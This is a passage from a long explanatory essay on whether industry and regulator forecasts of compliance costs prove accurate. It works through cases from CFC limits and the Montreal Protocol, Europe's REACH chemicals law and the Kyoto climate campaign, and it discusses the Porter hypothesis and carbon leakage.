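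Counting how many forecasts were too high and how many were too low can mislead because costs are probably skewed, with most rules costing somewhat less than the average and a few costing far more. If nine rules cost $50 million each and a tenth costs $550 million, the average is $100 million. A forecaster who cannot tell in advance which rule will be the expensive one, and who predicts $100 million for each, is right on average but too high for nine of the ten rules.

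Simpson gave several reasons to expect this pattern. Total cost is often the cost per factory multiplied by the number of factories, and multiplying two uncertain numbers gives a skewed result even if neither is skewed. If each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their product averages 0.25 but is below that about 60% of the time. Innovation could have the same effect if companies usually find a cheap way to comply and occasionally find none.

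The average ratio is misleading for a different reason. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, and the forecaster predicts the average, $100 million.

| Actual cost | Forecast | Forecast ÷ actual | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $100 million | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| $150 million | $100 million | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Average: $100 million | $100 million | 1.33 | 1.00 |

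The forecasts seem a third too high, even though they are right on average, because the ratio divides forecast cost by actual cost. Dividing by a small number gives a large result, so the low-cost outcomes raise the average ratio by more than the high-cost ones lower it, which is an example of Jensen's inequality. If the two possible costs were $10 million and $190 million, the average ratio would be 5.3, and the forecasts would still be unbiased. Dividing actual cost by forecast cost avoids the problem, as the last column shows, so a discount based on past errors should use the average of those ratios.

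Simpson then tested for bias directly. He collected 18 rules for which he could find both a forecast by regulators and a later estimate of total cost: eight from the Netherlands, six from the United States, three from Britain and one from Canada. He fitted a straight line through them:

actual cost = −0.092 + 0.948 × forecast cost

If the forecasts were unbiased, the first number should be 0 and the second 1. The standard errors, which measure how much chance could have moved the results, were 0.132 and 0.084. Given these errors, the two numbers were close enough to 0 and 1 that Simpson could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

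This does not prove that regulators are unbiased, because the slope is also compatible with forecasts around a fifth too high. The eight Dutch forecasts came from a programme with unusually good statistics, and only one of the 18 was from the EPA. Simpson called the results suggestive at best and was more struck by how inaccurate the forecasts were, with one rule costing almost five times its forecast and another about an eleventh.

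Simpson's objection helps industry much less. In Hodges's sample, eleven rules cost less than half of what industry had forecast and the twelfth also cost less than forecast, so on average the rules cost at most 54% of their forecasts. Industry's forecasts could still be unbiased if the sample happened to miss rare rules that cost far more than predicted. That would be true if, for example, one rule in twenty cost about ten times its forecast. A sample of twelve would miss such rules about half the time, but Simpson mentions no industry forecast that fell so far short.

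### Why forecasts miss

Innovation is the best-known reason that compliance costs less than predicted. Regulators usually have to show that companies can meet a limit with existing equipment, so their cost estimates leave out later inventions. In the sulphur dioxide case, they expected scrubbers, which clean power station exhaust gas, to remove 80–85% of the sulphur dioxide, but the scrubbers removed about 95%. Some solutions are very simple. When regulators set a limit for the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but Harrington and colleagues report that farmers changed their practices and destroyed three.

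But industry protests often delay a rule, and engineers use the time to find better methods. The original warning then looks absurd next to the final cost, although it might have been roughly right if the rule had taken effect at once.

Some forecasts are meant to be high. EPA staff who wrote limits on water pollution tried to estimate the most that compliance could cost, partly because a low figure might not survive a legal challenge. Agencies also get much of their data from the companies they regulate. A manager asked about a rule that may never pass has little reason to pay for a careful engineering study, and may quote the catalogue price of equipment instead. Companies can also be honestly mistaken about costs they already bear. ChemSec cites a 2007 study for the European Commission in which managers thought their environmental costs were much higher than they were.

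Regulators often soften a rule after estimating its cost. In a study of twelve EPA rules, two researchers found that every rule was changed during drafting in ways that saved money. Officials sometimes make such changes days before publication, without asking their economists for a new estimate. Underestimates also get more scrutiny than overestimates, because companies complain loudly if a figure is too low but have no reason to complain if it is too high.

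Some companies spend less than predicted on a safety rule because they only partly comply with it. OSHA's consultant expected three steel companies to spend $91 million to meet a 1976 limit on fumes from coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking. They spent $5 million to $7 million, mainly because they did not fully comply. Their low spending does not refute the warning that full compliance would be expensive, and workers did not get all the protection that the rule promised.

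### Honda and the Porter hypothesis

Sometimes a foreign company wins because it complies with a rule sooner. In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year. The big American companies said they could not do it in time. In 1972 Honda, which was then known mainly for motorcycles and had been making cars for less than a decade, announced an engine called the CVCC. In a small extra chamber beside each cylinder, a fuel-rich mixture ignited easily and then lit a much thinner mixture in the cylinder. The thin mixture burned more completely, so the engine could meet the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter.

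Honda sold the engine in the American Civic from the 1975 model year and licensed the design to Ford. The limits applied to every new car sold in the United States, wherever it was made, so Honda's advantage came from solving the problem early. That advantage shrank when the government postponed the full limits, and it faded as catalytic converters became the standard solution. Honda also benefited from the oil crisis of 1973, which made Americans more interested in small cars. The episode shows that a strict rule can help a foreign company, but this one helped Honda mainly because domestic companies responded slowly.

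The business scholar Michael Porter proposed a general theory of such cases in 1991. According to the Porter hypothesis, environmental rules push companies to innovate, and the resulting savings can offset some or all of the cost of complying. In the strongest version, companies under stricter rules become more competitive than their foreign rivals.

Good evidence supports the modest version. In half of the cases the Office of Technology Assessment examined, the rule led to changes in technology that had other benefits. PVC companies earned licence fees from their new processes, and the foundries' suppliers built export markets for low-formaldehyde resins. But the recycled-lead industry shrank under pressure from falling lead prices as well as safety and environmental rules, and the new technology OSHA had hoped for never succeeded commercially.

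The idea that rules usually pay for themselves has much less support. Simpson asks why companies would need a rule to make a change that was likely to save them money. Studies of company accounts also differ widely on hidden costs and savings. Harrington and colleagues cite one covering eleven industries, in which each dollar of reported environmental spending raised total costs by about 80 cents, because savings elsewhere offset about a fifth of the spending. In a study of the steel industry, however, a dollar of reported spending was associated with up to $12 of total cost. Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded in their 2017 review that environmental rules encourage clean technology, but that the gains do not seem large enough to cover the regulated companies' costs.

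### Rules that cost more than forecast

In 1988 the EPA estimated that a ban on the pesticide aldicarb would cost farmers $135 million. The agency correctly predicted which substitutes potato growers would use but overestimated how well those substitutes would work. A plant virus spread, and the lost potatoes alone may have cost more than $100 million, although potatoes had accounted for only about 15% of aldicarb use. The EPA later allowed the pesticide again in some places. Harrington and colleagues also mention that a rule requiring an extra brake light on cars cost about twice the forecast. The EPA's vehicle inspection programme cost slightly more per car than expected and reduced pollution by much less.

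Nearly all these comparisons omit some costs from both the predicted and the actual figures, such as managers' time, disrupted production and investments that companies never made. Economic models that follow price rises through the whole economy put the long-run cost of regulation 30–50% above what companies spend directly. Researchers can rarely check those models against what happened, but Stewart's old complaint that the usual figures omit delay and abandoned innovation is still fair.

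In 1993 the EPA issued a second limit on coke ovens. Of the rules whose costs were underestimated, this one comes closest to fitting the competitiveness argument. Harrington and colleagues judged that the agency had underestimated the cost of each unit of pollution removed. They cite the policy analyst John Graham, who found that steelmakers had not adopted the new technology the EPA expected and that the rule had helped to increase coke imports. Graham thought that people living near American ovens would breathe cleaner air, but that worldwide pollution from coke-making probably would not fall. His evidence was anecdotal, and coke imports had been rising before the rule.

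## Chemicals: ozone-destroying gases and Europe's testing law

The coke-oven limit could help foreign producers only because it did not apply to their ovens. In two large chemical cases, a similar gap between domestic and foreign rules narrowed within ten years, though people who make the competitiveness argument usually treat such gaps as permanent. A treaty extended limits on ozone-destroying gases to most of the countries that made them, and several of Europe's trading partners copied parts of its law on chemical testing.

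### The American aerosol ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic gases that companies once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields the earth from the most harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

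The American company DuPont then had more than half of the country's CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but asked the government to wait two or three years for the science. The company also warned that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

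Shoppers began turning away from CFC spray cans before the government acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax said it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other big brands followed. Federal agencies then banned nonessential uses of CFCs in spray cans from late 1978.

After the ban, American producers lost CFC sales mainly because American spray-can makers stopped buying CFCs from anyone. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban, while European companies such as Britain's ICI went on selling CFCs for spray cans. This does not mean that the Europeans took American customers, since CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price and companies therefore made them near their buyers.

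Suppose American producers sold 45 units in a world market of 100, all at home, and the ban eliminated 20 of those sales. They would then have sold 25 units in a market of 80, so their share would have fallen from 45% to 31% without any foreign company selling an extra unit.

Some of the lost sales also came from the consumer boycott rather than the ban. Foreign producers faced some limits too. *Stratospheric Ozone* (Nangle, 1989) records that Belgium, Canada, Norway and Sweden also banned CFC propellants. The European Economic Community cut their use by 30% and agreed not to expand its capacity to make CFCs. The lasting damage to American producers came from having too many factories for the remaining buyers. After inflation, the price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade.

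### The case against acting alone again

In 1980 the EPA proposed to limit the other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped other makers and users form the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which opposed the plan. Pressure for regulation soon eased because new scientific reports lowered the predicted loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%. The EPA never finalised the rule. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes, which it thought nobody would buy while cheaper CFCs were legal.

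When the alliance and DuPont later accepted limits, they wanted international ones. In the late 1980s Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, gave Congress the fullest argument against America acting alone. He said the United States accounted for only about a quarter of world production and use, so it could not save the ozone layer alone. Some companies might move to countries without limits, taking jobs with them. Other governments might also feel less urgency once they saw American emissions falling, as Thomas believed had happened after the aerosol ban.

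Nangle thought the EPA had underestimated America's bargaining power. Foreign companies wanted to sell in the American market, so Congress could combine strict limits at home with restrictions on imports from countries that refused to adopt them. The import restrictions would protect American producers and give other governments a reason to join.

### Why DuPont changed sides

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. The next summer two DuPont scientists concluded that growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. DuPont came out in favour of international limits in September 1986, after a similar announcement by the alliance.

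Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to gain from restrictions on CFCs. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. The substitutes were difficult to make and needed factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few competitors could enter the business. DuPont had already done some of the research. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, but only if governments took CFCs off the market.

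This better explains why DuPont wanted a treaty than why it accepted limits at all. In 1980 the main CFCs were already not very profitable, and DuPont had identified possible substitutes, yet it fought the EPA's proposal. By 1986 the ozone hole had made strict American rules likely whatever DuPont did. A treaty would also bind ICI and other European producers and create a world market for substitutes. DuPont's support also depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would give European producers no advantage.

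Nangle made a different prediction from the industry's interests, fearing that producers would delay the substitutes while they profited from high CFC prices. The EPA planned to give existing producers their CFC quotas for free, and it estimated that the resulting shortage would bring them an extra $2 billion to $5.7 billion by 2000. But DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs altogether, and in 1991 it urged the EPA to bring the deadline forward. This is consistent with DuPont expecting to earn more from the new chemicals than from CFCs, though by 1991 Congress had also reduced the incentive to delay by taxing the windfall.

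DuPont's explanation was more flattering. One manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects of the 1988 decision during the week it was made. That may be true, but according to Maxwell and Briscoe, the company had made the important choice two years earlier and clearly understood the commercial consequences.

### What the phase-out cost, and who won

In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, committing to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that did not join, which made it harder to profit from refusing to sign. In 1990 its members agreed to end production by 2000, and richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones comply.

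The substitutes were expensive, as DuPont had expected, but this caused few problems because most products contained so little of them. If the gas accounts for 0.5% of the cost of making a refrigerator, a tenfold rise in its price adds only 4.5% to the total. Some users found cheaper solutions. Electronics companies had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, and DuPont planned to sell them a replacement. They switched instead to water-based cleaners or to processes that needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

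These results show the flaw in the warning about $8 billion and 200,000 jobs. The figures included everything connected with CFCs, as though a refrigerator factory would have to close if it could not use a particular gas.

Maxwell and Briscoe found in 1997 that fewer than six large companies were collecting most of the gains. Small producers, especially in developing countries, lost out because they could not make the new chemicals and had no right under the treaty to license the technology. So strict rules favoured the big Western companies over rivals that faced looser rules or none.

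The industry later reversed its position in a similar way on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that replaced CFCs. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2021 American trade bodies praised new limits on HFCs for giving American companies an advantage abroad. Those companies had newer refrigerants to sell, as DuPont had in 1986.

### How REACH works

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), has a much larger scope. The EU adopted it in 2006 because authorities knew little about the hazards of most chemicals on the market and had to prove a substance was dangerous before they could act.

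Under REACH, a company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, with more data required for larger quantities. Officials check the files and can ask for further tests. They can put a very hazardous substance on a list, after which companies need permission for each use. They can also restrict or ban particular uses of a substance. Companies had until 2010 to register existing substances sold in the largest quantities, and until 2018 to register those sold in the smallest.

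Importers must register too, so a foreign company cannot avoid REACH by making a chemical elsewhere and shipping it to Europe. But a manufacturer outside Europe can use a listed substance without permission and sell the finished article to Europeans. European companies can also face higher costs than their rivals when they export. The law therefore gives foreign producers some advantage, but much less than a rule that applied only to European factories would.

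### Forecasts of ruin

The Federation of German Industries (BDI) hired the consultancy Arthur D. Little to estimate the new policy's effect on the German economy. In the consultants' worst case, Germany would lose 2.35 million jobs and more than 20% of its industrial production, according to ChemSec's *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* (2019). The BDI presented a second study in September 2003 and put the possible loss at 1.7 million jobs, as Carstens reported in *Chemicals policy ‘threatens German jobs’* (2003). The BDI's director general predicted that many companies would be "forced to relocate outside Europe".

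Both numbers exceed the whole European chemical industry's workforce of about 1.1 million. The consultants reached them by following costs and delays down the supply chain to carmakers, textile companies and other users of chemicals. In February 2003 Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, asked a group of experts to examine the first study. Their conclusions appear in the agency's *Methodological problems of assessing the economic impacts of EU chemicals policy*.

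The experts liked the study's detailed work on individual supply chains but found serious faults in what the consultants had built on it:

- They had no baseline. About a third of the chemicals in use would probably be replaced within ten years anyway, but the consultants attributed every loss to REACH.
- Time delays accounted for up to 90% of lost production in the mildest scenario, although companies would learn to plan for them and competitors in Europe would face the same ones.
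- The consultants did not model the chemical industry itself, and simply assumed that it would pass its costs on to customers.
- They exaggerated the danger of relocation. German carmakers compete largely on quality and technology and work closely with nearby suppliers, so a small rise in the price of chemicals was unlikely to drive them away.

The agency's job is to protect the environment, so it was not neutral, but most of these criticisms concern the arithmetic. Its experts also conceded that REACH could distort competition in industries with strong global rivals.

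A later French study predicted the loss of 360,000 jobs, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *French study evaluates consequences of REACH legislation* (2004). In a report for a European Parliament committee, Arthur D. Little predicted a 24.7% loss of production and a 2.9% loss of GDP (CORDIS, *REACH to stifle innovation hears Parliament committee*). A Green member objected that the report contained little new. One of the consultants replied that the work was independent, but admitted that it was partly an extrapolation from the earlier German study (Outsourcing-Pharma, *Euro Parliament unveils REACH study*, 2004). The German and Arthur D. Little forecasts were therefore not fully separate evidence.

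### Washington joins in

American companies also fought REACH, with their government's help. Internal documents published in *A Special Interest Case Study* (2004) show how closely the companies and the government worked together. The Democratic minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform wrote the report about a Republican administration, but it quotes the documents at length.

In March 2002 Secretary of State Colin Powell told 36 American embassies and missions to raise objections to REACH with their host governments. He wrote in his cable that it put $8.8 billion worth of products at risk. The figure came from a draft study in which the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade body, assumed that Europe might ban imports of computers and other goods. The staff found no sign that the American government had checked the figure. A year later, an American trade official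 asked companies for "themes" to use against the law. They supplied 11, all of which appeared in Powell's next cable. Officials and lobbyists also drew up a list of European countries to target.

The campaign partly succeeded. The leaders of Britain, France and Germany wrote to the Commission in September 2003 with concerns about the effects on industry. The next month the Commission exempted polymers from registration and relaxed the rules on chemicals in finished goods. The American Chemistry Council told its members that the "major intervention by the U.S. government" had helped win significant concessions.

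The German warning that REACH would drive production out of Europe doesn't explain why American chemical companies spent two years fighting the law, since they stood to gain from such a shift. They fought it because they expected it to apply to their own exports. A law can raise the cost of exporting to Europe as well as the cost of manufacturing there, so the German warning and the American objection could both be right. But the more REACH raised American exporters' costs, the less it would help them win European customers.

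### What REACH has cost

Cost forecasts differed so much partly because they concerned different drafts. The European Commission (2003) put the direct cost of its revised proposal at €2.3 billion over 11 years, over €10 billion less than the cost of the draft it had published that spring. A consultant who reviewed 36 studies preferred an estimate of €4 billion, according to the environmental news service edie.

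ChemSec contrasts a forecast of €20–30 billion by Cefic, the industry's European trade body, with an actual cost of €3 billion. The comparison is unfair to Cefic because the €3 billion covers only registration, while Cefic was forecasting the total cost of an earlier, stricter draft. The Commission's estimate for that draft must have been more than €12 billion, so Cefic's figure was at most about two and a half times as high. Adjusted for inflation, the €3 billion is slightly more than the Commission had forecast for the final proposal.

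According to the European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018), officials had expected companies to spend about €1.15 billion by 2010 to meet the first registration deadline, but a survey suggested €2.1 billion, with a range of €1.1 billion to €4.1 billion. Part of the difference was money that companies paid one another for existing test results, which is not a cost to the industry as a whole. Even so, regulators do not seem to have overestimated the cost in this case.

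The industry's better argument is not about the price of registration but about the combined cost of many rules, of which REACH is only one. *Cumulative Cost Assessment for the EU Chemical Industry* (Maroulis, de Kettenis and colleagues, 2016) added up the direct costs of the main EU laws from 2004 to 2014. The total was about €9.5 billion a year for the parts of the industry it covered. This was 2% of sales, but it equalled 30% of gross operating surplus, a rough measure of profit. Chemicals laws, including REACH and the rules on pesticides and labelling, made up 29% of the total, or about €2.8 billion a year, which is ten times the average annual cost of REACH registration.

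The estimate is rough. It rests on detailed data from 31 companies and a survey of 90, and Maroulis and colleagues assumed that every company complied fully. They left out some costs, such as products that companies withdrew, and all of the benefits. According to the Food Packaging Forum, the campaign group CHEM Trust complained that industry had supplied the data and that nobody had compared the costs with those in other regions. The missing comparison matters most here, because a cost that foreign rivals also bear gives them no advantage. The Commission said that the study allowed no firm conclusions about global competitiveness, according to CHEManager's *EU Regulatory Costs Double in Ten Years* (2016).

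The benefits are harder to count. The Commission still expects REACH to be worth about €50 billion to human health over 30 years, but admits it lacks the data to check. It has firmer figures for a group of nine restrictions and amendments, which it estimates bring more than €380 million a year in benefits at a cost of about €170 million.

### Did Europe's rivals stay unbound?

Some did and some did not. South Korea's version of REACH took effect in 2015. China adopted rules that resemble parts of it, although they differ a good deal in scope and in how companies comply. The United States reformed its law but still leaves it to the authorities to assess the risks of selected chemicals. The Commission's 2018 review gives these estimates of the cost of registering one new substance:

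| Place | Cost per new substance |
|---|---|
| China | €125,000 |
| Japan | €120,000 |
| Canada | €116,000 |
| European Union | €86,000 |
| South Korea | €50,000 |
| United States | €6,500 |

By this measure, the claim that rivals are not bound by similar rules is right about America but wrong about China. However, the table covers only new substances, and most of Europe's registration work concerned old ones. Enforcement is also uneven. In one set of inspections, 17% of products from outside the EU broke REACH restrictions, compared with 10% of products made inside it.

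### Why European chemicals have lost ground

Supporters of REACH used to point out that the industry was thriving, as ChemSec did in 2019 when it cited reports of rising sales and profits. That is no longer true. Cefic (2026) counts announced plant closures since 2022 totalling 37 million tonnes of capacity, about 9% of Europe's total, with the loss of 20,000 direct jobs. New investment has almost stopped. From 2004 to 2024, Europe's share of world chemical sales fell from 27% to 13%, while China's rose from 10% to 46%, according to SCI's *Chemical plant closures surge in Europe, investment drops*.

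By a crude calculation, about two-thirds of Europe's lost share reflects China's growth relative to everyone else. The share of sales held by everyone except Europe and China fell by about a third over those 20 years, from 63% to 41%. If Europe's share had fallen at the same rate, it would have been between 17% and 18% in 2024. The remaining four or five percentage points reflect some combination of European energy prices, weak European demand, regulation (including REACH, which took effect during the period) and anything else that set Europe apart.

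ChemistryViews reports that petrochemicals account for 48% of the capacity that companies plan to close, and that about half of this is in nine steam crackers, the huge plants that turn oil and gas products into the raw materials for plastics. If safety rules were the main cause of the closures, the products with the highest regulatory costs should have suffered most. Maroulis and colleagues found that these were pesticides, where the rules cost 23.2% of value added, and specialty chemicals, at 16.7%. The figure was 11.3% for basic organic chemicals, which include petrochemicals, and 2.7% for plastics. Yet Europe still exports more chemicals than it imports, thanks especially to its specialties, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Cefic publishes its 2025 facts figures report*.

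Steam crackers need enormous amounts of energy, and European gas cost about two and a half times as much as American gas throughout 2025. Companies cited uncompetitive energy costs as the main reason for 49% of the closures, according to OPIS's *Europe’s Chemical Industry Faces Fight for Survival*. That category includes the price of carbon permits, so climate policy is responsible for part of it. Chinese companies have also built very large plants that make the same basic products cheaply, and European customers are buying less. European factories ran 9.5% below their normal rate of use in 2025. In July 2026, weak demand and energy costs were still delaying a recovery.

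Cefic gives much the same explanation in its market reports. TKSD's *Cefic’s Chemical Trends Report Q4 2025 is Out!* (2026) summarises one in which Cefic blames weak demand, trade pressure and uncompetitive energy prices. The industry raises regulation more in its appeals to politicians. A competitiveness study commissioned by Cefic lists regulatory and administrative burdens alongside energy and environmental costs. In February 2026 the supporters of the Antwerp Declaration, an industrial appeal first issued in 2024, asked European leaders for "urgent and bold action" to restore competitiveness. The supporters include more than 1,300 companies, associations and trade unions, so the worry extends well beyond shareholders.

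The industry's strongest argument is that a company that could afford these rules when gas was cheap may be unable to now. It might absorb a cost equal to 30% of operating surplus in a good year, but the same cost could close a plant in a bad one. Roland Berger's *Europe's chemical industry structural reset* (2026) makes a similar point, listing increasingly complex regulation after demand, Chinese imports and energy, though the firm also wrote Cefic's report on closures. The argument is reasonable, but it concerns the total burden of regulation during a crisis and doesn't support the prediction that REACH itself would cause the crisis.

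Cefic made a new forecast in 2021, when the Commission was planning stricter rules on hazardous substances. It said two of the planned changes would eliminate at least 12% of the industry's product portfolio by 2040. Cefic's consultants had used information from more than 100 companies, which thought they could replace or reformulate about a third of the affected products. CHEM Trust replied that the industry was crying wolf again.

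The Commission has since changed direction, and in July 2025 it proposed simplifying rules on hazard labels, cosmetics and fertilisers. It estimated that this would save companies at least €363 million a year. Health campaigners objected that some carcinogenic ingredients could stay in cosmetics for longer. The estimated saving is about 4% of the annual regulatory cost that Maroulis and colleagues calculated for the decade to 2014. It may be worthwhile, but it would do little for a steam cracker operator that pays two and a half times the American price for gas.

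### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The American aerosol ban cost domestic CFC makers ground to foreign ones | Partly true | Their world share fell, but mostly because home demand shrank |
| Further American limits on CFCs alone would send companies and jobs abroad | Never tested | The treaty bound the main foreign producers first |
| REACH would cost Germany 1.7 million or more jobs | Never tested | The Commission softened the drafts on which the forecasts relied |
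| REACH would cut production by about a quarter | False | A loss of that size would exceed the slump of 2008–09, and the official reviews found nothing like it |
| REACH would drive companies out of Europe | Partly true at most | Companies reported some possible moves, but the later closures follow energy costs and Chinese competition more closely |
| The rules planned in 2021 would cost 12% of the industry's portfolio | Never tested | The forecast runs to 2040, and the plans have changed |

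## Fossil fuels: whether industry moves to countries with weaker rules

Europe's chemical makers blame their plant closures mainly on the price of energy, which climate policy deliberately raises. A limit on carbon dioxide makes coal, oil and gas more expensive for the factories that burn them, while a factory in another country may pay nothing for its emissions. Climate policy is therefore a good test of whether compliance costs drive industry abroad. In 1997, American companies and unions predicted that they would. Governments were then negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions.

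### The campaign against Kyoto

Governments had agreed in 1995 that the new limits would not apply to developing countries. The Global Climate Coalition, an alliance of fossil fuel companies and other opponents of climate policy, attacked this exemption in newspaper advertisements. Its *Don't risk our future* (1997) told President Clinton that "our world competitors", such as China, India, Mexico and Brazil, were pressing America to sign and had "everything to gain and nothing to lose".

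A related campaign, the Global Climate Information Project, had a budget of $13 million, according to *Weaponizing economics* (Franta 2021). In one of its television ads, a hand cut up a map of the world until the United States was almost alone. The narrator said that 132 of 166 countries were exempt and concluded, "It's not global and it won't work." The Climate Investigations Center's *Global Climate Information Project ClimateFacts.org 1997 TV Ads* contains the scripts, the campaign's website and its list of sponsors. The sponsors included trade bodies for the oil, steel, car and chemical industries, as well as the miners' and carpenters' unions. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, warned that the exemption would give multinationals a reason "to export jobs, capital, and pollution".

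The website's most specific predictions came from Argonne National Laboratory, a government lab that had studied the effect of a high fuel tax in developed countries only.

| American industry | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Basic chemicals | 20–30% moves to developing countries within 15 to 30 years |
| Aluminium | All primary smelters close by 2010, if the tax covers every form of energy |
| Steel | Employment falls by 65% |
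| Cement | 23–35% shuts down and imports replace it |
| Oil refining | Output falls by 20%, because demand falls |

In July 1997 the U.S. Senate voted 95–0 for *S. Res. 98*, known as the Byrd–Hagel resolution. The nonbinding resolution set two conditions for any climate treaty. Developing countries had to accept "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period as industrialised ones, and the treaty must not seriously harm the American economy. The resolution listed "trade disadvantages" among the possible harms.

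The Kyoto agreement that December required the United States to cut its emissions 7% below their 1990 level and required nothing new from China or India. Vice President Al Gore said the administration would not send it to the Senate until important developing countries took a meaningful part, and the administration never sent it. In *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), George W. Bush said he opposed the treaty because it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the economy. He announced his opposition publicly on 29 March, as edie reported.

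The campaigners were right that the treaty did not bind these rivals. Within ten years of the Kyoto conference, China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide. But the campaigners had only forecasts as evidence that American industry would have lost business to China because of the treaty.

### The forecasts that the oil industry bought

Many of the forecasts came from Charles River Associates, a consulting firm that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade body, hired repeatedly from 1991. Franta, a historian, reconstructed how the firm's economists estimated in 1997 what a treaty would cost. They assumed that without one, industrialised countries' emissions would grow by about 60% by 2030. They then calculated how much energy prices would have to rise to cut energy use enough to return emissions to the 1990 level. They arrived at a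 carbon price of $200 to $350 per ton of carbon in 2010 and $430 to $580 in 2030.

The model included clean energy, but assumed its price would be six times that of fossil fuel throughout the forecast, or four times in the optimistic case. It also left out every benefit of slowing climate change. Paul Bernstein, one of the economists, told Franta that he still thought the cost analysis was sound, but regretted not having been able to tell "the whole story".

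Politicians quoted the results as though the firm were independent. The National Association of Manufacturers cited the firm in warning of 250,000 lost jobs, and a year later Senator Mike Enzi cited it for a loss of 3.1 million. The figures came from different reports, but a twelvefold gap should have made listeners ask what each report assumed.

The firm's results only partly supported the claim that foreign rivals would win. According to the summary on the campaign's own website, energy-intensive American industries would lose markets to competitors in countries without limits. The coalition's advertisement had said that developing countries had nothing to lose, but according to the same summary, they would also end up poorer as a whole because customers in rich countries would buy less from them.

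### Lee Raymond in Beijing

Two months before the Kyoto conference, the head of Exxon spoke to an oil industry congress in Beijing. Critics of the company often say he urged developing countries to resist limits, while American industry was complaining at home that those countries had none. The text of the speech, Raymond (1997), in *Energy*, supports a slightly weaker version of this claim.

Raymond pointed out that most proposals excluded China, Indonesia and their neighbours, and said that companies in industrialised countries would be "seriously handicapped". He told his hosts that their countries would suffer anyway, because their exports would fall as their customers' economies slowed. He then said he hoped the region's governments would "work with us to resist policies that could strangle economic growth". The policies he had been describing were limits on rich countries. He said that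 developing countries needed to burn more fossil fuel, but he did not explicitly ask China to refuse limits of its own.

He also cited the Senate's 95–0 vote as proof that everyone would suffer from the proposals, but left out that the senators had demanded limits on countries such as China. Exxon belonged to the API, which was sponsoring advertisements that complained of China's exemption. The industry was using the exemption to argue against the proposals in Washington while its most prominent executive was telling the exempt countries that they needed more oil. This inconsistency is a reason to doubt the industry's motives, but factories might still have moved.

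### How a carbon limit could move industry

Production can shift abroad when foreign producers who pay nothing for carbon undercut domestic ones and take their customers, or when a domestic company builds its next plant in a country without carbon limits. Emissions can also move abroad even if production doesn't. If rich countries burn less oil and coal, world prices fall and other countries burn more.

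Economists measure carbon leakage as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. If a country cuts 90 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 30 million as a result, the leakage rate is 33%. The Charles River forecast implied the same rate, with every three tonnes cut in industrialised countries reducing world emissions by only two. Later economic models have mostly put the rate between 2% and 20%, according to the research review in *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* (Kuusi and Wang, 2022).

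The average hides large differences between industries. In rough figures, at a carbon price of €80 a tonne:

| Product | CO₂ emitted | Carbon cost | Typical price | Cost as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tonne of cement | 0.6 tonnes | €48 | €100 | 48% |
| A tonne of steel from a blast furnace | 2 tonnes | €160 | €650 | 25% |
| A car containing a tonne of that steel | 2 tonnes, from the steel | €160 | €30,000 | 0.5% |

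Carbon pricing most exposes industries to foreign competition when they have both a high carbon cost and a heavily traded product. *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan) found that the carbon cost contained in European products ranged from 0.1% to 50% of the price. A carmaker is unlikely to move to save half a percent. A steelmaker might, because steel is cheap to ship by sea and differs little between mills. Cement has the highest carbon cost, but it is so heavy for its price that inland plants face little foreign competition, though plants near a port face more.

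Models show the same differences between industries. Kuusi and Wang cite a simulation of an American carbon tax in which the leakage rate was 7% overall but above 50% for iron and steel.

### What happened under Europe's carbon market

Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the American evidence on environmental rules in 1995 and found little sign of a large effect on competitiveness. They suggested this was because compliance was a small part of most companies' costs, other rich countries had fairly similar rules, and American companies building plants abroad tended to use modern, cleaner designs anyway. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reached a similar conclusion in 2017, except for some polluting industries that use a lot of energy.

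Early researchers could also have missed real effects. Smarzynska and Wei (2001), in *Pollution Havens and Foreign Direct Investment*, point out that countries with lax environmental rules often have corrupt officials. If corruption scares away as many investors as lax rules attract, lax rules will seem to make no difference in a simple comparison of countries.

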